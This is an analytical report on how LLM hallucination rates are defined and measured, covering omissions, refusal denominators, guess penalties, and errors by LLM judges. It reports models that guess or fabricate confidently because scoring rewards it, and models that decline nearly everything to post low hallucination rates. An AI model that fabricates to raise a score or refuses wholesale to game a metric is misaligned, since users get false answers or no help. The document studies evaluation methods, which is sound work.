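Most definitions of hallucination don't catch this omission. The report supports everything in the summary, so the summary is faithful by Maynez and colleagues' standard. It also passes a factuality test, because all its stated claims are true. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it passes if the tester lists only stated claims. The tester could also list the implied claim that the surveyor found nothing serious, which is false. Liu and colleagues already accept an implied claim when they say that an agent hallucinates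 by trying to click a button that doesn't exist. But readers can disagree about what a text implies, so including implied claims would make it harder to list claims consistently.

Recall reflects the omission but understates its seriousness. The summary covers 19 of 20 findings, so its recall is 95%. Jafari and colleagues' weighting helps only a little. If the foundations get the top rating of 5 on both scales and every other finding gets a 2, the foundations count four times as much as any other finding, but the weighted recall is still 83%. A rule that fails any summary with a serious omission would catch it. The Harvey legal test has a similar rule, that work must meet every criterion to pass, but the test's makers have to think of the missing fact in advance.

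Misinformation researchers approach the problem more directly. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the impression a news preview (a headline and an image) gives with the one the full story gives. To do the same with the survey, a tester could ask people who read only the summary and people who read the whole report whether the house had a serious defect, then compare the two groups' answers.

Any summary of a complicated event has to leave out some of the complexity, so an omission alone doesn't show that a text misleads. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) found that leaving out complexity was more common in real news than in misinformation. An omission misleads if the missing material would change what the reader believes about something that matters.

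### Whether omissions belong in the headline rate

One position is that omissions are a different fault from hallucinations and should be counted separately. Asgari and colleagues point out that every summary has to leave things out, and how much depends on the context and the reader. A specialist may want only two lines from a consultation that a family doctor would want in full. There is no comparable reason to want invented facts. The two faults also need different fixes, since telling a model to write more may reduce omissions but gives it more chances to make things up. Fox and colleagues describe a trial under Britain's medicines regulator in which an AI judge treated omissions from radiology summaries as unsupported statements, while radiologists distinguished between the two.

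The opposing view is that a headline figure should reflect the main risk to the user, which in medical advice is often omission. Gringras argues that developers improve what evaluators grade and neglect the rest, so a test that penalizes only false statements pushes models toward saying too little. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar drug in a note can question it, but nothing in the note points to an allergy that the scribe left out.

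Omission isn't always the larger problem, though. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used visual input as well as audio recorded medication histories with 36 wrong entries and only 10 missing ones, out of 2,160. No standard ratio lets a reader estimate omissions from a hallucination rate, so evaluators have to measure omissions directly.

The better solution is probably to keep "hallucination" for what the model adds and to report major omissions next to it, in the same unit. The two percentages can't meaningfully be added when one is a share of note sentences and the other a share of transcript sentences. For Asgari and colleagues' notes, a hospital would learn much more from "19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions per 100 notes" than from "a 1.5% hallucination rate". A hospital that wants a single number could use the share of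 notes with at least one major error of either kind.

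## Counting refusals and choosing the denominator

When a model declines to answer a question, testers can either keep that question in the denominator of the hallucination rate or take it out. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Three rates from one set of grades

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, gives each answer one of four grades. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) illustrate the grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

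| Grade | Example | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | c |
| Partial | 25 | p |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | i |
| Not attempted | The model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source | a |

These four numbers give three different hallucination rates. In the table, a "missed" question is any question the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
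|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per question | i / (c + p + i + a) | How many wrong answers people get for every 100 questions they ask |
| Wrong answers per attempt | i / (c + p + i) | How likely an answer is to be wrong, once the model has given one |
| Wrong answers per missed question | i / (p + i + a) | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one |

Artificial Analysis publishes the third as its hallucination rate. Vectara's leaderboard, which leaves out the articles a model declined to summarize, uses the second. A model that declined every question would score 0% on the first and third and have no score on the second because it made no attempts.

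Partial answers don't count as wrong in any of the three rates. So a model that rounds to "25" because it is unsure of the decimal does as well on the third rate as one that declines to answer.

Jackson and colleagues' grader marks a reply "not attempted" only if it contains no answer, so "I'm not certain, but perhaps 28.0" should count as incorrect. The grade also doesn't depend on why the model declined. Refusing a medical question for safety reasons counts the same as admitting ignorance and can lower the hallucination rate.

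The instructions matter too. Jackson and colleagues tell each model, which can't look anything up, that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than answering wrongly. Without those instructions, the models would probably decline less often.

### A ranking that reverses

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for its release in September. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly. It gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8%. Those wrong answers made up 23.8% of all questions and 25.5% of its attempts.

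Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, is far more cautious. According to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), it answered 9% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 14%, the lowest on the leaderboard at the time. It was therefore wrong on about 13% of all questions. Leaving aside partial answers, it attempted only about 22% of the questions and got about 59% of those wrong.

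| Model | Correct | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per missed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 25.5% | 72.6% |
| Command A+ | 9% | 13% | 59% | 14% |

For every 1,000 questions, Fable gives about 672 right answers and 238 wrong ones, and Command A+ gives about 90 right and 127 wrong. Cohere could accurately advertise a hallucination rate one-fifth of Fable's by counting wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including refusals, while Anthropic could accurately say that Command A+'s rate is more than twice Fable's by counting them as a share of answers given. People who use Command A+ will see fewer wrong answers, but any answer it gives is more likely to be wrong than right.

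The 2025 results contain a similar case. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. Haiku declined far more often, but when the models did answer, both were wrong a little under 60% of the time, excluding partial answers.

The newest models' scores come from version 1.1 of the test, which has different questions, so they aren't comparable with those above. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 79% correct. Its published scores imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, 13% of those it attempted and 57% of those it didn't answer correctly. The last figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the scores are rounded.

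Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so neither was wrong on more than 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. A model with that rate that answered half the questions correctly would do well on all three measures, since it would be wrong on 2% of all questions and about 4% of its attempts.

The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the older questions in August 2026 was 1%, from the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Larger models generally answer more of these questions correctly, but a tiny model can still get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly all of them.

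### The net score and the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which combines right and wrong answers:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and partial answers and refusals count as zero. Fable 5.1 scores 43 and Command A+ scores −4, so Fable does much better on this measure even though its published hallucination rate is much worse.

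The two measures often rank models differently. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the net score soon after the test's launch, with 13 points. Its hallucination rate, however, was 88%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first on both net score and accuracy but 15th on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about its release.

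A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered such behavior rare in practice, because the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. Command A+ has since attempted only roughly 22%.

In version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and hallucination separately instead of using the net score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%.

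A model that declined everything would get no points for accuracy and all 5 for non-hallucination. A model that always answered, and never gave a partial answer, would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its misses would be wrong answers. It would need to get half the questions right to earn the same 5 points.

### How earlier tests treated refusals

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, measures whether a model avoids stating falsehoods. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave it would score 100%. As a safeguard, TruthfulQA also scores whether answers are informative, and that model would score zero, but the safeguard is lost when only the truthfulness score is quoted.

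SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. A model can't score well by declining most questions, because the first percentage would be low.

However, the combined score can still reward guessing. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. It has 40% of all questions right and 66.7% of its attempts right, for a combined score of 50%. If it guesses on the 40 it declined and gets 12 right, both percentages and the combined score become 52%. The score rises by two points even though the number of wrong answers increases from 20 to 48.

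In general, an extra guess raises this score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for the model above means any chance above 25%. According to Jackson and colleagues, the SimpleQA paper also suggested an alternative score in which a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns none and a wrong answer incurs a penalty. AA-Omniscience's net score uses this method with a one-point penalty.

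### The case for penalizing guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models optimized for such tests learn to guess, as students do on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for mistakes.

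*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes up this argument and lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that training can create the same incentive. Developers often train models to maximize an automated score meant to reflect what people prefer. If long, confident answers score higher, the model learns to produce detailed fabrications.

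Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will solve the problem while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They want to change how existing tests are scored. Each question would include the penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident.

If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is q can then expect to gain

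q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays off only above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Ordinary scoring has a threshold of zero.

The threshold can determine which model scores higher. The table applies these penalties to the results for Fable 5.1 and Command A+ and shows their scores in points per 100 questions.

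| Threshold | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 67 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 43 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −4 | −29 |
| 90% | 9 | −147 | −106 |

Command A+ overtakes Fable at a threshold of about 84%. At 75% and above, both do worse than a model that declines everything. This comparison is a little unfair to both models, because their instructions asked them to be "confident" without giving a number. If the instructions had said that a wrong answer would lose nine points, the models might have declined many more questions, which is why Kalai and colleagues want instructions to state the threshold.

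OpenAI illustrated the argument in its announcement of the paper by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, while GPT-5 Thinking Mini declined about half the questions.

| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong per attempt | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong per missed question | 33% | 99% |

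o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but GPT-5 Thinking Mini has a clearly lower hallucination rate under all three definitions, so the choice of denominator changes only the size of the gap in this example. The comparison is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they give. It doesn't show that accuracy-based tests caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

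### Replies to the argument

A wrong attempt isn't always harmful. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it said that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. Penalizing failed attempts on a test like SWE-bench could therefore make models less useful, at least where errors are easy to detect.

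Thresholds also work only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. Command A+ had instructions to answer only when confident, but most of its answers were wrong. Changing the scoring gives developers a reason to improve this ability but not a method for doing so.

A third reply is that developers can train models to decline without waiting for the main leaderboards to change. Google's rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon a year later. The questions and the grader changed in between, but a drop that large almost certainly reflects a change in the models. Many prominent tests still give credit only for right answers. For example, HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has the model state its confidence, but Artificial Analysis reports only the share of correct answers.

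Google's improvement supports Kalai and colleagues' view that models don't have to guess, but it counts against their stronger claim that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing the scoring of existing tests. Google may have been responding to AA-Omniscience, the kind of additional hallucination test they thought would not be enough. However, Artificial Analysis counts that test's hallucination rate directly in its main index, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

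### Whether the third rate penalizes knowledge

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate leaves out every question a model answers correctly. As a model learns more, only its hardest questions remain in the denominator, so its rate can rise even if it makes no additional mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. Its developer then improves it so that it correctly answers 40 of the questions it used to decline, while its other responses stay the same.

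| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Declined | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong per question | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong per attempt | 20% | 11% |
| Wrong per missed question | 17% | 50% |

The model is plainly better, but its published hallucination rate would triple. This happens only when the model correctly answers questions it previously refused. If it had instead corrected some of its wrong answers, the rate would have fallen.

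Part of the difference between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 comes from this effect. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the net score didn't change. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, which on its own looks like a serious decline in honesty. If Fable 5.1 had missed as many questions as Fable 5 did, its rate would have been 68.8% with the same number of wrong answers. So about four of the nine points come from the smaller denominator, and the other five from additional wrong answers.

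The effect carries over to the Intelligence Index. Under the version 5.0.1 weights, AA-Omniscience would contribute 10.04 points to the index score of a model with roughly Fable 5.2's results: 79 questions correct, 12 wrong and 9 declined. If the model learned the answers to three of the questions it had declined, it would gain 0.3 points for accuracy but lose 0.48 for hallucination, because its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 67%. AA-Omniscience's contribution would fall to 9.87, even though the model's net score would rise from 67 to 70. The loss is small, but a model shouldn't lose any points for replacing refusals with right answers.

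The reply to this objection is that the rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, which only missed questions can show. Accuracy already measures knowledge. Even if a model answers many history questions correctly, it shouldn't invent dates when it lacks the right ones. Artificial Analysis takes this view when it praises Command A+ as a model that "knows its limits".

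This reply has considerable merit, and the different denominators can't fully explain the gap between Command A+ and Fable 5.1. Command A+ gave wrong answers to about 13% of all questions. Even if all of those were among the 32.8% that Fable missed, Command A+ would have given wrong answers to only about 39% of Fable's missed questions. Fable gave wrong answers to 72.6% of them. Command A+ therefore does decline more often on the questions that Fable can't answer.

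But a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining often, even if it declines at random. Suppose a model would get 40% of questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 80% of them at random. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 200, getting 80 right and 120 wrong. Its accuracy would be 8%, its hallucination rate would be 13%, and 60% of its attempts would be wrong. These figures are almost the same as Command A+'s. Command A+ probably doesn't decline at random, but its published scores don't rule that out.

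A tester could check whether the refusals were justified by making the model answer the questions it declined. If it gets nearly all of them wrong, the refusals were justified. If it gets 40% of them right, the same rate as on the questions it originally answered, its refusals were unrelated to whether it could answer correctly.

The fairest way to compare two models' honesty is probably to use only the questions that neither answers correctly. Both models then have the same denominator, and neither is penalized for answering more questions correctly. This requires each model's grade on every question, not just its totals.

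### Which denominator to use

The rate per attempt is the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have already received. A company that puts a chatbot on its website might care more about the rate per question, since it determines how many wrong answers customers get. The company would also need to know how many questions the chatbot declines, because customers who get no answer will have to call.

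The rate per missed question matters most when another tool can take over. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy but low hallucination rates may suit systems that can pass questions to other tools, such as a search engine. A wrong answer would prevent that handover, because nothing would signal that the model needed help. With Command A+, however, the system would have to pass on more than three-quarters of questions like these, and most of the answers it kept would be wrong.

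Testers can avoid choosing a denominator by publishing the number of correct, partial, incorrect and declined answers. Readers can then calculate all three rates and the net score at any penalty. They can't do this from a hallucination rate alone, and adding accuracy still leaves the number of attempts uncertain unless the tester also reports how many answers were partial or declined.

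## Choosing the judge and allowing for its errors

The measured hallucination rate depends on how the judge applies the tester's written definition. If the definition counts true additions to a summary as hallucinations, but the judge lets most of them pass, the published rate reflects a more lenient definition than the written one.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can miss a hallucination or flag a sound output. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags. Together they determine the published figure:

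measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and checks 10,000 outputs from each of two models. Model A hallucinates in 3% of its outputs and Model B in 6%. The last row shows the result if the judge wrongly flags 10% of Model A's sound outputs, perhaps because Model A paraphrases more freely.

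| Model | True rate | Hallucinations caught | Sound outputs flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 240 of 300 | 485 of 9,700 | 7.3% |
| B | 6% | 480 of 600 | 470 of 9,400 | 9.5% |
| A, if the judge dislikes its style | 3% | 240 of 300 | 970 of 9,700 | 12.1% |

Model B hallucinates twice as often as Model A, but its measured rate is only 1.3 times as high. With the style problem, Model A appears worse.

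False positives cause most of this damage. A judge that caught only half the hallucinations but never flagged a sound output would give measured rates of 1.5% and 3%, both too low but in the right proportion. A false-positive rate of 5% keeps the measured rate at 5% or above no matter how good the model is. It also means two-thirds of the outputs flagged for Model A (485 of 725) are sound.

### Human annotators

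Testers usually treat human verdicts as the truth when they measure other judges' errors, but people disagree and make mistakes too. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists, and got a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.582 when "questionable" summaries were a separate category.

The rule for combining annotators' verdicts also affects the rate. Bao and colleagues gave each FaithBench summary the worst label that any annotator chose, which made 424 of the 750 summaries (56.5%) "unwanted". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* used the same annotations but required a majority of annotators to support a label. That lowered the number to 396 (52.8%).

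Long documents make answers harder to judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon, presents TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 examples in which models answered questions from supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. A team of eighteen annotators labeled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

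Chen and colleagues therefore collected several labels for each item. In the first round, two people labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest of the data, the researchers removed the least accurate annotators and used three per example. If three people were each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes were independent, the majority answer would be right about 87% of the time.

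Having people check every summary is too expensive for a large leaderboard. If 100 models each summarize 7,700 articles, having one person check each summary would take 770,000 verdicts, so testers use software for most of the checking and people for a sample.

### Trained classifiers

HHEM, the detector used for Vectara's leaderboard, is a small classifier. Its developers trained the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, partly on RAGTruth's human labels and keep the other details of its training confidential.

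*HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of an upgrade, gives an example. The source is a short passage about *Boyhood* that doesn't mention who directed or wrote the film, but the summary names a director and two writers. The first open version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. With the leaderboard's threshold of 0.5, the summary would count as sound under the old version and as a hallucination under the new one.

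The main advantages of a classifier are speed and low cost. According to Vectara, HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds to check a text of 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card. RAGAS, a program that splits a response into claims and has a language model check each one, can take 35 seconds with GPT-4.

HHEM's accuracy is modest. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, written largely by Vectara's own researchers, compares it with language models on four sets of human-labeled summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's sensitivity and the share of sound outputs it passes. A judge that guesses at random or flags everything scores 50%.

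| Test set | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (summaries by older systems) | 76.6% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth (news summaries) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| TofuEval (meeting summaries) | 69.4% | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 62.5% | 63.3% |

HHEM did best on summaries by pre-ChatGPT systems, whose errors tend to be easier to spot. Its accuracy also depends on how much text it receives at once. On FaithBench, its balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when it scored each claim in a summary separately.

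In the original FaithBench test, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62%, and HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52%. These scores may not reflect accuracy on ordinary summaries, because HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o were among the five detectors whose disagreements decided which articles went into FaithBench. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, at least two are wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%, however well they do on ordinary ones.

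On difficult summaries, most detectors make far more errors by missing hallucinations than by wrongly flagging text. For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent.

Vectara's leaderboard seems to have the same problem. The lowest rate in the August version, which Vectara (2025) published before changing the articles, was 0.6%. Since a measured rate includes false positives, HHEM can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of that model's sound summaries. Missed hallucinations are the bigger concern. If HHEM caught only 30% of the model's hallucinations, the true rate could be as high as 2%.

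A classifier can also perform much better in testing than in use. Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral model to detect hallucinations and tested it on HaluEval, where a language model had written false answers on request. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 99.6%. It scored 67% on RAGTruth and 66% on TRIVIA+, where models had produced the hallucinations naturally. Errors written on request apparently differ from sound text in ways that are easy to learn, so a vendor's claim of near-perfect detection means little unless the test used natural errors.

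More complex methods aren't always better, either. Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared several ways of checking short hotel descriptions. A simple count of the words a description shared with its source had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, and often beat more sophisticated methods on unfamiliar data. However, changing "has a pool" to "has no pool" would barely affect a word-overlap score.

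### Single language-model judges

A language-model judge receives the output, written instructions, and usually a source or a reference answer. A tester can easily change the definition of a hallucination by rewriting the instructions, but the judge doesn't necessarily follow the definition it is given.

Vectara originally argued against such judges. It worried about their cost, an "echo chamber" when one language model assesses another, and stability. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as judges on RAGTruth with the same prompt template as an earlier study, and found that their precision (the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinated) and recall (another word for sensitivity) had nearly swapped compared with that study. Vectara suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in between.

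Swapping a judge's precision and recall can more than triple the measured hallucination rate without changing the judge's F1 score. A judge with 90% precision and 50% recall flags about 56 outputs for every 100 that are hallucinated. A judge with 50% precision and 90% recall flags 180.

Vectara sells HHEM, so it had an interest in this argument, and its researchers later built a language-model judge themselves, FaithJudge.

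FaithBench has ten human-labeled summaries of each article. FaithJudge assesses each summary using the other nine as examples, with annotations showing which passages are hallucinated and why. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this method reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with at most 69% for the same model without examples.

The table shows how often FaithJudge flagged summaries with each human label.

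| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13% |

Vectara's written standard doesn't allow true additions, but FaithJudge passed 60% of the summaries whose worst problem was a benign one. It flagged 421 of the 750 summaries (56%), a rate that doesn't match either definition. The human rate is 53% if only unwanted summaries count and 73% if all three kinds do.

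The number of examples given to FaithJudge also matters. With more examples, it caught more hallucinations but also wrongly flagged slightly more faithful summaries. Both effects would raise a model's measured hallucination rate even if its summaries stayed the same.

FaithJudge produces a better ranking than HHEM. It put 6 of the 45 pairs among ten models in the opposite order from the human annotators, compared with 16 for Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard. Part of that gap may reflect the leaderboard's larger set of articles. FaithJudge also needs people to label several summaries of every article first, so a tester can't use it on new articles right away.

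On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt did about as well as any other detector, with 82% recall and 60% precision. About 35% of the answers were hallucinated, but these figures imply that the judge flagged about 47% of all answers, including 29% of the sound ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a model that hallucinated in 5% of its answers, the measured rate would be 32%. Its errors may be less frequent on ordinary answers, because Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. But all the detectors did worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters, which are common in real use.

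Chen and colleagues also looked at what happens when the labels used to check a judge are wrong. They had a language model label the test answers, and its labels matched the human ones only 75% of the time. They then scored several detectors against both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1 against model-made labels | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three examples | 0.93 | 0.69 |
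| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an optimized prompt | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers for consistency) | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral classifier | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The first two detectors score very well against the model-made labels because their prompts extended the prompt that produced those labels, so they repeated many of the same mistakes. A company that reports 93% agreement between its judge and another language model's labels may have shown only that the two models make similar mistakes.

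Random mistakes have the opposite effect. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the first detector's score fell from 0.69 to 0.61. Wrong labels in training did less harm, lowering the fine-tuned classifier's score from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64.

The most favorable result for language-model judges comes from an easier task. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked language models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. Five language-model judges then received a list of the false statements found across all the biographies and had to identify which ones appeared in each.

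| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Statements flagged per 100 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 | 89 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, is the number of hallucinations each judge would report divided by the true number. Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closest to the right total even though it missed 43% of the false statements, because its false alarms nearly offset the misses. An accurate total therefore doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, and the two kinds of error could stop offsetting each other on a model with a different error rate.

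Monperrus acknowledges that these judges couldn't detect a falsehood that wasn't already on the list. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.93 measures how well it matches text to known errors, which is much easier than finding new ones.

### Panels and favoritism

A panel of judges can reduce errors if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges each have the 80% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate from the first example, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel's sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.7%. It would measure Model A at 3.4% and Model B at 6.1%, close to the true rates of 3% and 6%.

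In practice, judges tend to make errors on the same cases. On FaithBench, o3-mini alone had a balanced accuracy of 84%. A majority vote of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o reached 80.7%, and adding o3-mini to that panel gave 80.2% because the weaker judges outvoted it.

The other reason to use a panel is that a language model might be lenient toward its own outputs or those of related models. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 10% of outputs, and the judge is from the same family as the second. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate and catches 80% of the first model's hallucinations but only 60% of the second's, the measured rates would be 12.5% and 10.5%.

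Evidence that judges favor models from their own family in hallucination tests is limited. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* includes a small check with three judges from different companies, and none ranked itself first. o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 31 of its own responses hallucinated and 29 of o3-mini's. This is mildly reassuring, but the check compares only rankings. A better test would compare each judge's verdicts with human labels and calculate its sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for its own family and for other models.

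Some panels limit the effect of favoritism without reducing ordinary errors. For its office-work test, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only one judge decides each verdict. The same judge grades every model on a given criterion. If one judge favors its own model family, only about a third of the verdicts are affected. But no second judge reviews a verdict, so this kind of panel is no more accurate than its average member.

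### Correcting a rate with human labels

A tester can correct a measured rate by having people check a random sample of the outputs the judge flagged and another of those it passed. Suppose the judge flags 950 of Model B's 10,000 outputs, and people find hallucinations in 101 of 200 flagged outputs and 8 of 600 passed ones. That implies about 480 hallucinated outputs among those flagged and 121 among the rest, for a total of 601, or 6.0%. With samples of this size, the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 7%.

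Checking only the flagged outputs isn't enough, because it would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed hallucinations. The corrected rate would then be 4.8%.

This method needs new human labels for every model. A cheaper option is to measure the judge's errors once and rearrange the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For Model B, this gives (9.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which is 6%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labeled ones.

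The judge's error rates may differ between models. In the example where it wrongly flagged Model A's outputs more often because of their style, the measured rate was 12.1%. Correcting that with the usual 5% false-positive rate gives 9.5%, which is more than three times the true rate, and Model A still looks worse than Model B. The tester would need labels for Model A's own outputs to discover the problem.

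The labeled set may be harder or easier than the outputs being tested, so the judge's error rate may differ between them. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of consistent summaries on FaithBench. If a model had a measured rate of 8% on ordinary articles, subtracting 13% would give a negative rate, so the judge would have to make fewer false alarms on those articles than on FaithBench.

A small labeled set leaves too much uncertainty, especially when hallucinations are rare. If the judge flagged 9 of 188 sound outputs, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 9%. Model B's corrected rate would then be between 0.7% and 9%, even if we knew the judge's sensitivity exactly.

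A weak judge makes this worse, because the formula divides by the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 52%, that difference is 4 percentage points, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 25-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction can only align the rate with the human labels. If the annotators did not count true additions as hallucinations, the corrected rate will exclude them too, even if the written definition includes them.

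### When Artificial Analysis changed its grader

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the language model that grades answers on AA-Omniscience from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It said it chose the new grader for its strong agreement with human judgment, and that the effect of the change was small. Most models' scores on its Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

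Hallucination rates could have changed much more than the index did, but the announcement doesn't give the rates from before and after the switch. VentureBeat reported that the hallucination rate and AA-Omniscience accuracy each had a weight of 6.25% in version 4.0 of the index. If the weights were the same in August, a hallucination rate could move by almost 16 points and shift the index by less than one.

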